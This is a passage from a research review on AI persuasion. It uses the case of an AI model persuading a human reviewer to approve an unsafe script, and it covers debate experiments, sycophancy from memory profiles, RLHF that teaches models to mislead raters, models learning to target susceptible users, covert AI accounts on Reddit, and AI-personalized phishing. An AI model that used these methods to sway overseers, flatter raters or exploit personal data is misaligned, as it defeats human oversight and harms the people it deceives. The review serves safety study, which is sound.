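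The researchers tried hard to find people who could persuade better than the AI. They held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 survey participants and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues. The professional canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All three groups competed for a top prize of £1,000.

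| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | About 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

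The coaching did not significantly improve the debaters' results, although it let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Even the highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders, 9.9 percentage points, was 4 points below the AI's average.

The AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue (5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less). This is mildly reassuring about the reviewer, who knows her subject better than most participants knew theirs. But a knowledgeable person could still be easy for both AI and humans to persuade.

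### Shorter and slower messages

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. When the researchers limited an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 pp (interval 2.8 to 5.5), to the same level as the coached debaters' (difference 0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations had about as many turns as before, so the drop did not come from people leaving early.

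The loss is nearly ten times the average gain from personal data in the 2025 experiments, which suggests that limiting throughput could help protect overseers. But the constrained AI still moved opinions by more than 9 percentage points, about as much as some of the world's best debaters did after coaching.

The test of the constrained AI changed length and speed together, so we cannot tell which of them mattered. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed only length. Their AI argued against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and telling it to be concise roughly halved the length of its responses without substantially reducing its effect. But they chose their sample size to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of about 30%, which is what the constrained AI lost. They also cut length much less, since the constrained AI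 wrote less than a fifth as much as usual.

### Why more claims might persuade

The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the constrained one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also bad at spotting errors. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong. The reviewer could check some claims about her own database, but she might not be able to check 37 in one conversation.

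These correlations don't prove that making more claims causes more persuasion, because the groups differed in other ways. One comparison also fits this explanation poorly. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims but was no more persuasive than the coached debaters, who may have chosen better ones.

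Costello and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then had an AI argue against it. Across two experiments with 2,193 participants in total, they changed one feature of the exchange at a time. The AI still persuaded participants when it was told to inform rather than persuade, and when participants expected a debate. Only telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoning substantially reduced the effect. So factual arguments probably cause much of the persuasion, even if counting claims is a crude way to measure them.

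The AI in these experiments tailored its arguments to answer each participant's own reasons. A single message based on those reasons worked about as well as a whole conversation. This supports the idea that conversation and personal data can replace each other.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* offers three possible explanations for why making more claims would persuade people. Each claim may add a little, people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If the last explanation is right, an AI can make up for not knowing someone by making more claims.

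Suppose each reviewer would accept only one of ten arguments for the script, and the right argument varies between reviewers. An assistant with room for two arguments and no personal data would include the right one 20% of the time. If a reviewer's messages showed which argument she would accept, the assistant could include it every time. With room for all ten, it could do so without the messages.

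Personal data would then be most useful in short messages, such as a permission prompt. Its small added effect in long conversations would be a poor guide to its effect in short messages. Limiting message length could also make personal data more useful to the persuader. None of these experiments tested this by varying both message length and the persuader's access to personal data.

### Whether people argue back

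Persuasion also depends on how much people resist it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments from a paper of the same name by Tomaino and Jung in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies.

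People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used words such as "but" and "however" less often and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino suggests that people see little point in trying to change an AI's position because they think it is fixed. Arguing helps people resist persuasion because it makes them think of more reasons for their own view.

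Further experiments support the explanation. Tomaino reports that the AI's advantage shrank when participants heard that the AI could be persuaded, and when they had the explicit goal of persuading it. The advantage disappeared when they received a message they could not answer.

Other studies suggest labelling a chatbot as AI makes little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 13.1 points with an AI label and 12.6 points without one, and the experiment ruled out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. These results may be compatible with Tomaino's. People without the label could have realised they were talking to a chatbot, whereas Tomaino's comparison group believed they were talking to a person.

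PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes a study in which AI conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not participants recognized their partner as AI. This finding is harder to reconcile with Tomaino's results. The topic may matter, since people can argue about morning exercise from their own experience but may have no ready answer to detailed evidence about a conspiracy theory.

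Telling people that an AI is trying to persuade them has had mixed results too. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. Costello and colleagues found no substantial reduction, although they could have missed a modest one.

The reviewer already knows that the assistant wants her approval. If she can only click "allow" or "deny", the request resembles Tomaino's one-way message, and the AI's advantage may not apply. In a longer exchange, if the assistant revises its plan whenever she objects, she would see that it can be persuaded, which might encourage her to argue. If she stays quiet, the assistant learns fewer of her objections from the conversation and would gain more from finding them in her old messages.

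### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers who had tested AI against debaters and canvassers contacted their participants again. In the experiments on political opinions, 2,782 people gave new ratings after a median of 10 months. Among them, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp and was no longer detectable.

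How reassuring this is depends on the overseer's task. If an auditor writes a report months after talking to a model, much of the model's influence may have worn off. But if the reviewer gives the assistant standing permission to change the database, that permission remains after the opinion behind it has faded. The follow-up also cannot show what happens to someone who talks to the same AI every day, because repeated conversations could renew the effect or add to it.

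*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cautions that its persuaders and participants were strangers, and that AI's advantage may not extend to human persuaders whom people already know and trust. A colleague who tells the reviewer not to run the script might therefore have more influence than the debaters had. But after eight months the assistant is also familiar to the reviewer, and the experiments did not test how persuasive a familiar AI is.

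### From opinions to actions

Most persuasion experiments measure what people think, but a reviewer who approves a script is taking an action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both opinions and actions in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models spent an average of seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and electoral reform. Participants counted as signing only if they entered their name and email address on a separate website.

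The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. If 20 out of 100 reviewers would approve the unsafe script without hearing an argument for it, effects of that size would raise the number to about 33 or 40. This is only an illustration, because signing a petition takes little effort and nobody in the study had a duty to refuse. The researchers also paid participants, and Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns that turning AI's persuasive ability into real-world influence may be harder.

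AI also persuaded people to donate more to charity. In the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with a control conversation, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

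AI can therefore have large effects on simple actions as well as on opinions. But the methods that worked best for opinions did not work best for actions. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between effects on support for the petition and effects on signing it was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, neither statistically significant.

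These correlations are very imprecise because they are based on so few points. A standard approximation gives intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Chance errors in the measured effects also push such correlations towards zero. So the experiments found no evidence of a link between the two kinds of effect, but they do not rule out a moderate one.

The results for information are stronger evidence of a gap between changing opinions and getting people to act. In the first experiment, a prompt to provide information about the issue increased support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but they raised signing by almost the same amount, about 12 and 13 pp. In the second, the information strategy was among the best for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 pp,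 so information did lead people to act, but no more than other methods did.

The gap may exist because changing someone's mind and getting them to act are different tasks. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the increase in signing was concentrated among people who did. A reviewer who thinks the script is dangerous needs a reason to change her mind, but one who is already leaning towards approving it may need only a reminder. An assistant with access to a reviewer's messages might be able to tell which she needs.

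This makes it harder to infer from experiments on opinions how personalization affects decisions such as approving a request. Personal data added 0.43 percentage points to opinion change, a small effect compared with that of information. But information lost its advantage when the outcome was signing a petition, so the ranking may not hold for actions. Hackenburg and colleagues include the comparison of personalized and generic messages among those that researchers need to repeat with behavioural outcomes.

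Personal data could add more to persuasion when the goal is to get people to act. The most effective strategy combined all the others. The next two were helping people plan exactly when and how they would sign (21.2 pp) and leading them through increasingly specific commitments (20.6 pp). Personal data could help with both. For example, the assistant could suggest a gap in the reviewer's calendar, or remind her that she had promised a colleague the release by Friday.

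The gain from personal data could also be small if almost any competent appeal works about as well as another. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points, so the choice of strategy made only a modest difference once someone was in the conversation.

The experiments on charity posts and stock rankings measured choices, but neither tested whether personal data can get someone to accept a bad option, such as an unsafe script.

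## What models learn about people and how it changes their answers

A workplace assistant would rarely have a questionnaire that the reviewer had filled in about herself, as the models in most persuasion experiments do. It would have to use her ordinary writing to infer what she is like and what she might accept. What it learns could also change its answers when nobody has told it to persuade her, since models often agree more with a user when they have information about that user's views.

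### Inferring facts from ordinary writing

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine language models to infer eight attributes, such as age, income and location, from the comments of 520 Reddit users. Small clues were often enough. In one example, a comment complained about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make that manoeuvre. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labour. Standard anonymization tools helped only partly, because slang and context still revealed many attributes.

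The 85% covers only attributes that the researchers could infer themselves by reading the profiles, since they had no access to the true answers. They produced 1,184 labels, or little more than two of the eight attributes per person, so the figure does not mean that a model can discover 85% of what there is to know about someone.

Opinions may be harder to infer than facts. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students, then had models describe each student's political views. The students judged GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. With only 38 students, each figure has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

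A model can also work out who an anonymous writer is. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent summarized each person's posts, searched the web for candidates and checked them against the summary. It correctly identified 226 people (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

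These people were probably easier to find than most, since they had not tried to hide. But the same method worked on interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details partly removed. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent named 11. Lermen and colleagues checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, though they could not be certain. In a separate test, matching accounts that belonged to the same person across Reddit's film communities was much harder. When the researchers required 99% of matches to be right, their system found only 2.8% of the pairs.

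The assistant already has the reviewer's name, so identification would matter more for raters and auditors who work anonymously. Identification could still link her to posts she wrote under another name, where she may be more open about her job than in messages her employer can read.

### Predicting which arguments will work

A persuader who knows someone's age or politics may still not know what will change her mind. In the simple model of targeting, the gain depends on how well the persuader can predict people's responses, and most persuasion experiments do not measure this.

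In *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and give an award to any reply that changes it. They used each person's earlier posts and comments to predict which replies had earned the award. Each person had 784 of these on average, a far longer record than the models received in the persuasion experiments.

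The system first wrote a question about the person that the post did not answer. For a post on health policy, the question might be whether the person values individual autonomy over collective benefit. The system then searched the old posts for an answer, summarized what it found in a short profile, and gave the profile to a model that made the prediction.

The table shows two measures of accuracy. F1 combines the share of successful replies that the model found with the share of replies it predicted would succeed that did. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a successful reply above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

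| Predicting model | F1 without history | F1 with history | AUC without history | AUC with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The rise in F1 from 0.33 to 0.47 may overstate the improvement, because F1 can rise simply when a model predicts success more often. AUC doesn't have this problem, and it rose by only 0.03 for the same model. Hundreds of old posts helped that model rank a successful reply above an unsuccessful one in about three more pairs out of every hundred, and they didn't help GPT-4o mini.

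General-purpose profiles often made predictions worse. One earlier method of summarizing a user's history lowered GPT-4o mini's F1 score from 0.25 to 0.08. Park and colleagues conclude that which profile is useful depends on the topic and on the model that will use it. Even their trained search was only slightly better than picking old posts at random (0.621 against 0.608, where 1 is a perfect ranking).

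This is some evidence that it is hard to predict how easily a person can be persuaded, even from a long record. But the predicting models were weak by current standards, and an award also depends on chance, such as which replies the person reads. The reviewer's record may also be more useful than a Reddit user's old comments, which may have nothing to do with the opinion under discussion, because it includes her past decisions on similar requests.

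### How personal context changes answers

An assistant may be able to tell what the reviewer would like to hear even if it can't predict what will persuade her. Jain and colleagues ran a fairly realistic test of what models do with that knowledge. They gave five models either the students' conversations with a chatbot, which averaged 90 queries per student, or a short memory profile made from those conversations. The models then answered requests for personal advice, and another model judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

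The memory profiles increased agreement with the user by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement increased significantly with the full conversations (25%) but not with the profiles, and GPT-5.1's did not change significantly with either one. Artificial conversations containing no information about the user also increased agreement, by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of the effect did not depend on personal information.

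The models' political explanations moved towards a student's own perspective only when the model could infer that student's views accurately. In those cases, the shift was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting, because a user may be right. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, each designed to elicit agreement, and tested 14 models with different material placed before the message.

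| Material before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement (pp) |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.5 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation about science and maths | +2.4 |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about science and maths, no profile | −1.5 |

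The result with another user's profile shows that merely having a profile in the prompt didn't cause the increase. But the researchers wrote each message for a particular fictional user, so the correct profile was unusually relevant. They call the experiment a controlled stress test, and real memory would often contain nothing useful about the question.

The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Without any personal material, the rate already ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models, so an employer could reduce the problem more by choosing a different model than by removing the profile. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it.

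The way a system stores personal data may matter as much as the amount. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems made models more sycophantic than the full chat history did, and traced a substantial part of the increase to the step that extracts memories from conversations. One possible reason is that a summary keeps a user's mistaken belief but leaves out the discussion that corrected it. If so, replacing the reviewer's full messages with a short profile to protect her privacy might make the assistant more likely to tell her what she wants to hear.

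*PersistBench* (2026) tested five models and found that turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy but left an average failure rate of about 30%. Some of those failures may not be real, because the judging model was still shown the stored beliefs and may have wrongly concluded that an answer was repeating them.

### When personal data makes a model more independent

Personal data doesn't always make a model defer to the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models by adding to their prompts randomly generated descriptions of users' age, education, personality and similar traits. The models generally became more emotionally supportive, but the effect on the substance of their answers depended on the model's role.

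When users asked for personal advice, the models questioned the assumptions behind the request more often, sometimes by connecting the problem to the user's traits. When users asked whether they were to blame in a dispute, the models became more supportive without changing how they assigned blame. In debates, where the model and user were more like equals, the models became more open to the user's side. In a longer, ten-round test, one model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent drew on invented personal experience.

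The results for advice seem to conflict with the increased agreement in the students' experiment, but the type of data may explain the difference. A random description of someone's personality rarely shows what she thinks about the question, while two weeks of her own conversations might. The results for political explanations and for other users' profiles suggest that a model needs relevant information before it can echo someone's views. The type of data wouldn't explain why random descriptions weakened the models' resistance in debates, so their role probably matters too.

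When the reviewer asks her assistant whether a script is safe, it is an adviser. Knowing that she tends to rush on Fridays might even help, because the assistant could point this out to her. If it warns her about the script and she argues back, the exchange is closer to a debate, and the assistant may drop a correct warning.

### Winning approval without a plan to persuade

Suppose the reviewer writes, "We're already late, and this looks fine to me. OK to run?" The assistant, whose memory profile records that she hates delays, replies that the script looks good and praises her careful reading. A tendency to agree and some knowledge of what she wants are enough to get an unsafe script approved, even if the assistant has no goal of its own.

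An assistant persuading reviewers to run the script will push all of them towards approval, while this kind of sycophancy will also support a reviewer who wants to refuse. The overall effect of sycophancy therefore depends on which way reviewers already lean. Under deadline pressure many will lean towards approval, and an assistant that agrees with them removes a check they may be relying on.

One experiment casts doubt on flattery as a means of persuasion. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 616 people in the UK to a control group or to a spoken conversation of up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o about feminism. In one group the model defended the fixed position that feminism had gone too far, and in another that it had not gone far enough. In a third group it had no assigned position. It was not told to persuade anyone.

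On a scale from 0 to 10, opinions moved by 0.96 towards "not far enough" in the group where the model argued for that position, and by 0.38 towards "too far" in the group where it argued for the opposite. In the third group, where the model had no assigned position, opinions moved by 0.37 towards "not far enough". So a model can influence people without anyone asking it to, apparently because of its own leanings.

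Sycophancy was not associated with how opinions changed (estimate −0.05, interval about −0.54 to 0.44). But when the model was more sycophantic, people tended to like the conversation more, feel that the model agreed with them more, and rate it as more persuasive.

The result for opinions is weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests:

- The researchers did not randomly assign sycophancy. They used another model to detect it in the transcripts.
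- The detector found sycophancy in about nine out of ten conversations, which left only around 40 for comparison.
- The analysis appears to measure movement along the feminism scale rather than towards the model's side. If flattery helped the model in both groups with opposite positions, the two effects could partly cancel out.

Even a reliable null result would be weak evidence about the reviewer who already thinks the script looks fine, because the assistant only needs to leave her opinion unchallenged. The higher ratings matter more for overseers whose job is to score answers. A rater who gives a flattering answer a higher score has made an oversight mistake, even though her opinion of the subject has not changed.

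### What training on approval rewards

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare or rate answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. If raters make predictable mistakes, this process can reward answers that exploit those mistakes.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens without any personal data. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the answers within 3 to 10 minutes. Training made answers more convincing but barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in two versions of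 the story task, and from 30% to 48% in programming.

The programming result seems especially relevant to the reviewer. The judges usually checked a program by running a few simple tests, and training had rewarded the model for passing simple tests. The incorrect programs it learned to write were harder to read and often passed every test the judges ran.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could judge answers only by whether they sounded right. When the critics fixed these problems in one version of the story task and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% instead of making the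 answers misleading.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions of the experiment. The original finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models therefore still stands, but there is doubt about whether competent training would produce such models. The original team replied, they say, that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation. That defence is somewhat convincing for oversight, since a reviewer with ten minutes and a partial view of the database also has to judge partly by what sounds right. But it doesn't justify hiding the story from the model that has to answer questions about it.

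Later work suggests that human raters favour agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human preferences. In one, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points, and they were often largest where agreement was justified.

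Who the raters are and what instructions they get seem to affect how much they prefer agreeable answers. When users made invalid moral claims, volunteers who chose between two models' answers on a public website favored more agreeable answers by 23.4 points. People recruited from five countries for a dataset on differences in values favored less agreeable answers by 2.3 points.

Many developers now also use AI judges, which can introduce their own bias. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rules for "social harmony", the rules rewarded answers that avoided correcting users who were wrong. A small model trained on rules that emphasized 20 such values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The researchers had picked the values most likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

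Approval can also mislead developers about a finished model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of releasing it in April 2025. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, and the company released it. OpenAI adds that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

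### Learning to target susceptible people

If a model can see who is judging it, training on approval could teach it to treat people differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed this with simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful desires, such as wanting to take drugs. Most approved of sensible advice, but a small group approved when the chatbot encouraged the desire. Background notes implied that the users in this group were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers repeatedly collected the users' approvals and disapprovals and trained the model on them.

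Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice, because treating the two groups differently earns more approval. If 98 of 100 users approve only of sensible advice and two approve only of encouragement, sensible advice for everyone earns 98 approvals, but giving each user what they approve of earns 100. A model can gain the last two approvals only if it has information that distinguishes the two groups.

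Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users were susceptible, a company that checked 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. The model that targeted users scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering out bad conversations before training sometimes made the behaviour subtler. In a booking task, filtering led a model to discourage users from booking at all instead of lying about failed bookings.

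The experiment demonstrates a mechanism, but it used simulated users, so it cannot show how common such targeting would be among real people. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. Still, the result makes the earlier example of one reviewer in fifty with an exploitable fear more realistic, because a model could learn to identify her through ordinary training, without anyone designing a persuasive strategy.

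Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters have some protection because a model usually has no information about the person who will score its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it can't tailor them to an individual. The exception is raters who talk to the model before scoring it, since their messages contain information about them. A company would remove this protection if it trained an assistant on approvals from reviewers whose messages the assistant could read.

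## Field tests, incidents and the record of deployed systems

Most participants in the experiments so far knew they were in a study and had agreed to read or talk to whatever the researchers gave them. Outside such studies, people can ignore a message and may lose something by acting on it. Field evidence is more realistic, but it rarely includes a comparison between personalized and generic AI messages, so it seldom shows what personal data added.

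### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where the award for changing someone's mind is called a delta. They described the results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract written while the experiment was still running. They randomly assigned each post to receive one of three kinds of reply:

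- Generic replies came from models that saw only the post.
- Personalized replies came from models that also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, as guessed by another model from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- "Community aligned" replies came from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
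|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The premium was therefore 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* nevertheless reported it under a subheading saying that personalized AI had the highest persuasive power. The results cover 478 posts, or about 160 for each kind of reply, so the interval for the premium is roughly −7 to 10 points. To detect a premium of 1.2 points reliably, the researchers would have needed nearly 16,000 posts for each kind of reply.

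People on ChangeMyView explain their opinions and reasons when they post, so even the generic models could answer the poster's own reasons. The personalized models also received only five attributes guessed from the 100 posts and comments, and nothing else from that history. The experiment therefore tested demographic tailoring, much like the earlier experiments with political messages, but it did not test what a model could do with a long record of someone's writing.

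The AI's lead over human users was much larger than the premium, and even the generic replies did better than about 98% of regular commenters. Some of this lead may come from how the researchers produced the replies. For each post, models wrote 16 drafts and another model picked the best one. Some replies also contained lies. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter.

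When the experiment became public in April 2025, one of the main objections was that the forum's users had not agreed to take part. The forum's moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university not to publish the research, arguing that publication would encourage more such experiments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, so the extended abstract has never become a full paper. The university's ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

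Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because harmful AI persuasion in the real world will probably also be unethical. This is a good reason to take the AI's overall success rate seriously. It is less relevant to the reviewer, who knows she is dealing with a software assistant and would not believe it had once been a trauma counselor.

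### Phishing emails

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link. Researchers send harmless imitations to measure how many people click, so phishing is one of the few areas with data on what people actually do, often at work.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 people in four groups. Of those who received a personalized email written by AI, 54% clicked the link. The rate was also 54% for emails by human experts and 56% for AI emails with some human help, compared with 12% for a control group that received arbitrary phishing emails. With about 25 people in each group, the three higher rates have a margin of error of about 20 points.

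No group received a generic email written by AI. The gap between 12% and 54% therefore combines the effects of personal facts, better writing and a more plausible pretext, and nobody can tell from these groups how much the personal facts contributed.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, did include a generic AI email. They tested 7,741 employees of a German university, who knew a phishing exercise was coming but not exactly when. They report that AI personalization almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails.

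That comparison mixes employees who had public information online with employees who didn't. The researchers could personalize emails only for the first group. Nearly half of the staff had no public information, so they received generic emails and made up most of the generic groups. They also clicked less, perhaps because more of their accounts were inactive. The researchers had foreseen this and sent generic emails to a random sample of the employees with public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

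| Email | Click rate, everyone who received it | Click rate, only people with public information |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| AI, generic | 3.7% | 6.8% |
| Human, personalized | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| Human, generic | 4.1% | 4.9% |

These rates are shares of delivered emails. Shares of emails sent give a fairer comparison, and Czybik and colleagues report those as 10.0% for personalized AI emails and 6.0% for generic ones.

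Among people with public information, the AI emails' advantage in click rate falls from 6.7 percentage points to 3.6. The smaller estimate rests on only 18 clicks in the generic group, and a rough calculation gives an interval from just below zero to about 6 points. Combining the two generic emails gives a click rate of 5.9% and a gap of 4.5 points, clearly above zero. The personalized emails therefore almost certainly did better, though by less than the headline figure.

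Personal data may still not explain the whole gap. Every generic AI email was the same invitation to a survey about communication at the university. The personalized emails covered many subjects, including conferences and possible collaborations. If people find a conference more interesting than a survey, some of the gap comes from the choice of subject. The model picked subjects to suit each recipient, so that choice is partly a result of personalization, but a generic email about a popular conference might also have done better than the survey invitation.

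More data did not lead to more clicks. Among people with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked on the personalized AI email and 5.6% on the generic one, a gap of less than one percentage point. For people with short or medium profiles, the gap was about five points. But the researchers could not randomly assign how much information about someone was online, and well-known academics may be more careful with email.

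A researcher with phishing experience wrote 99 of the delivered emails from the same public information, and 24.2% of the recipients clicked, more than twice the rate for AI. The AI emails came from small open-source models, which may have made poor use of the facts they had. The human result is more worrying because more capable models could get closer to it. No published field test of this size has tried such models with a generic AI email for comparison.

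Francia, Hansen and colleagues (*Engineered Persuasion*, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that contained one of four levels of detail about their work. The odds that people said they would click rose by 28% with each level, which would roughly double them from the lowest level to the highest. This is weaker evidence about behaviour, because participants knew the emails were fake and no link worked. Even the lowest level named the person's employer, so the study had no fully generic message. Participants often became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, which fits the earlier finding that false data can reduce persuasion more than correct data increases it.

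A phishing email comes from a stranger pretending to have a legitimate reason to write, and workplace facts make the pretence believable. The reviewer's assistant already has a legitimate reason to write to her, so such facts would help it less. Still, clicking a link between meetings is more like approving a script than rating agreement with a housing policy is. The university staff had also been told to watch for suspicious messages, as a reviewer might be.

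### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An assistant could also try to change someone's mind gradually while giving ordinary help. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested this by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation.

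Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation.

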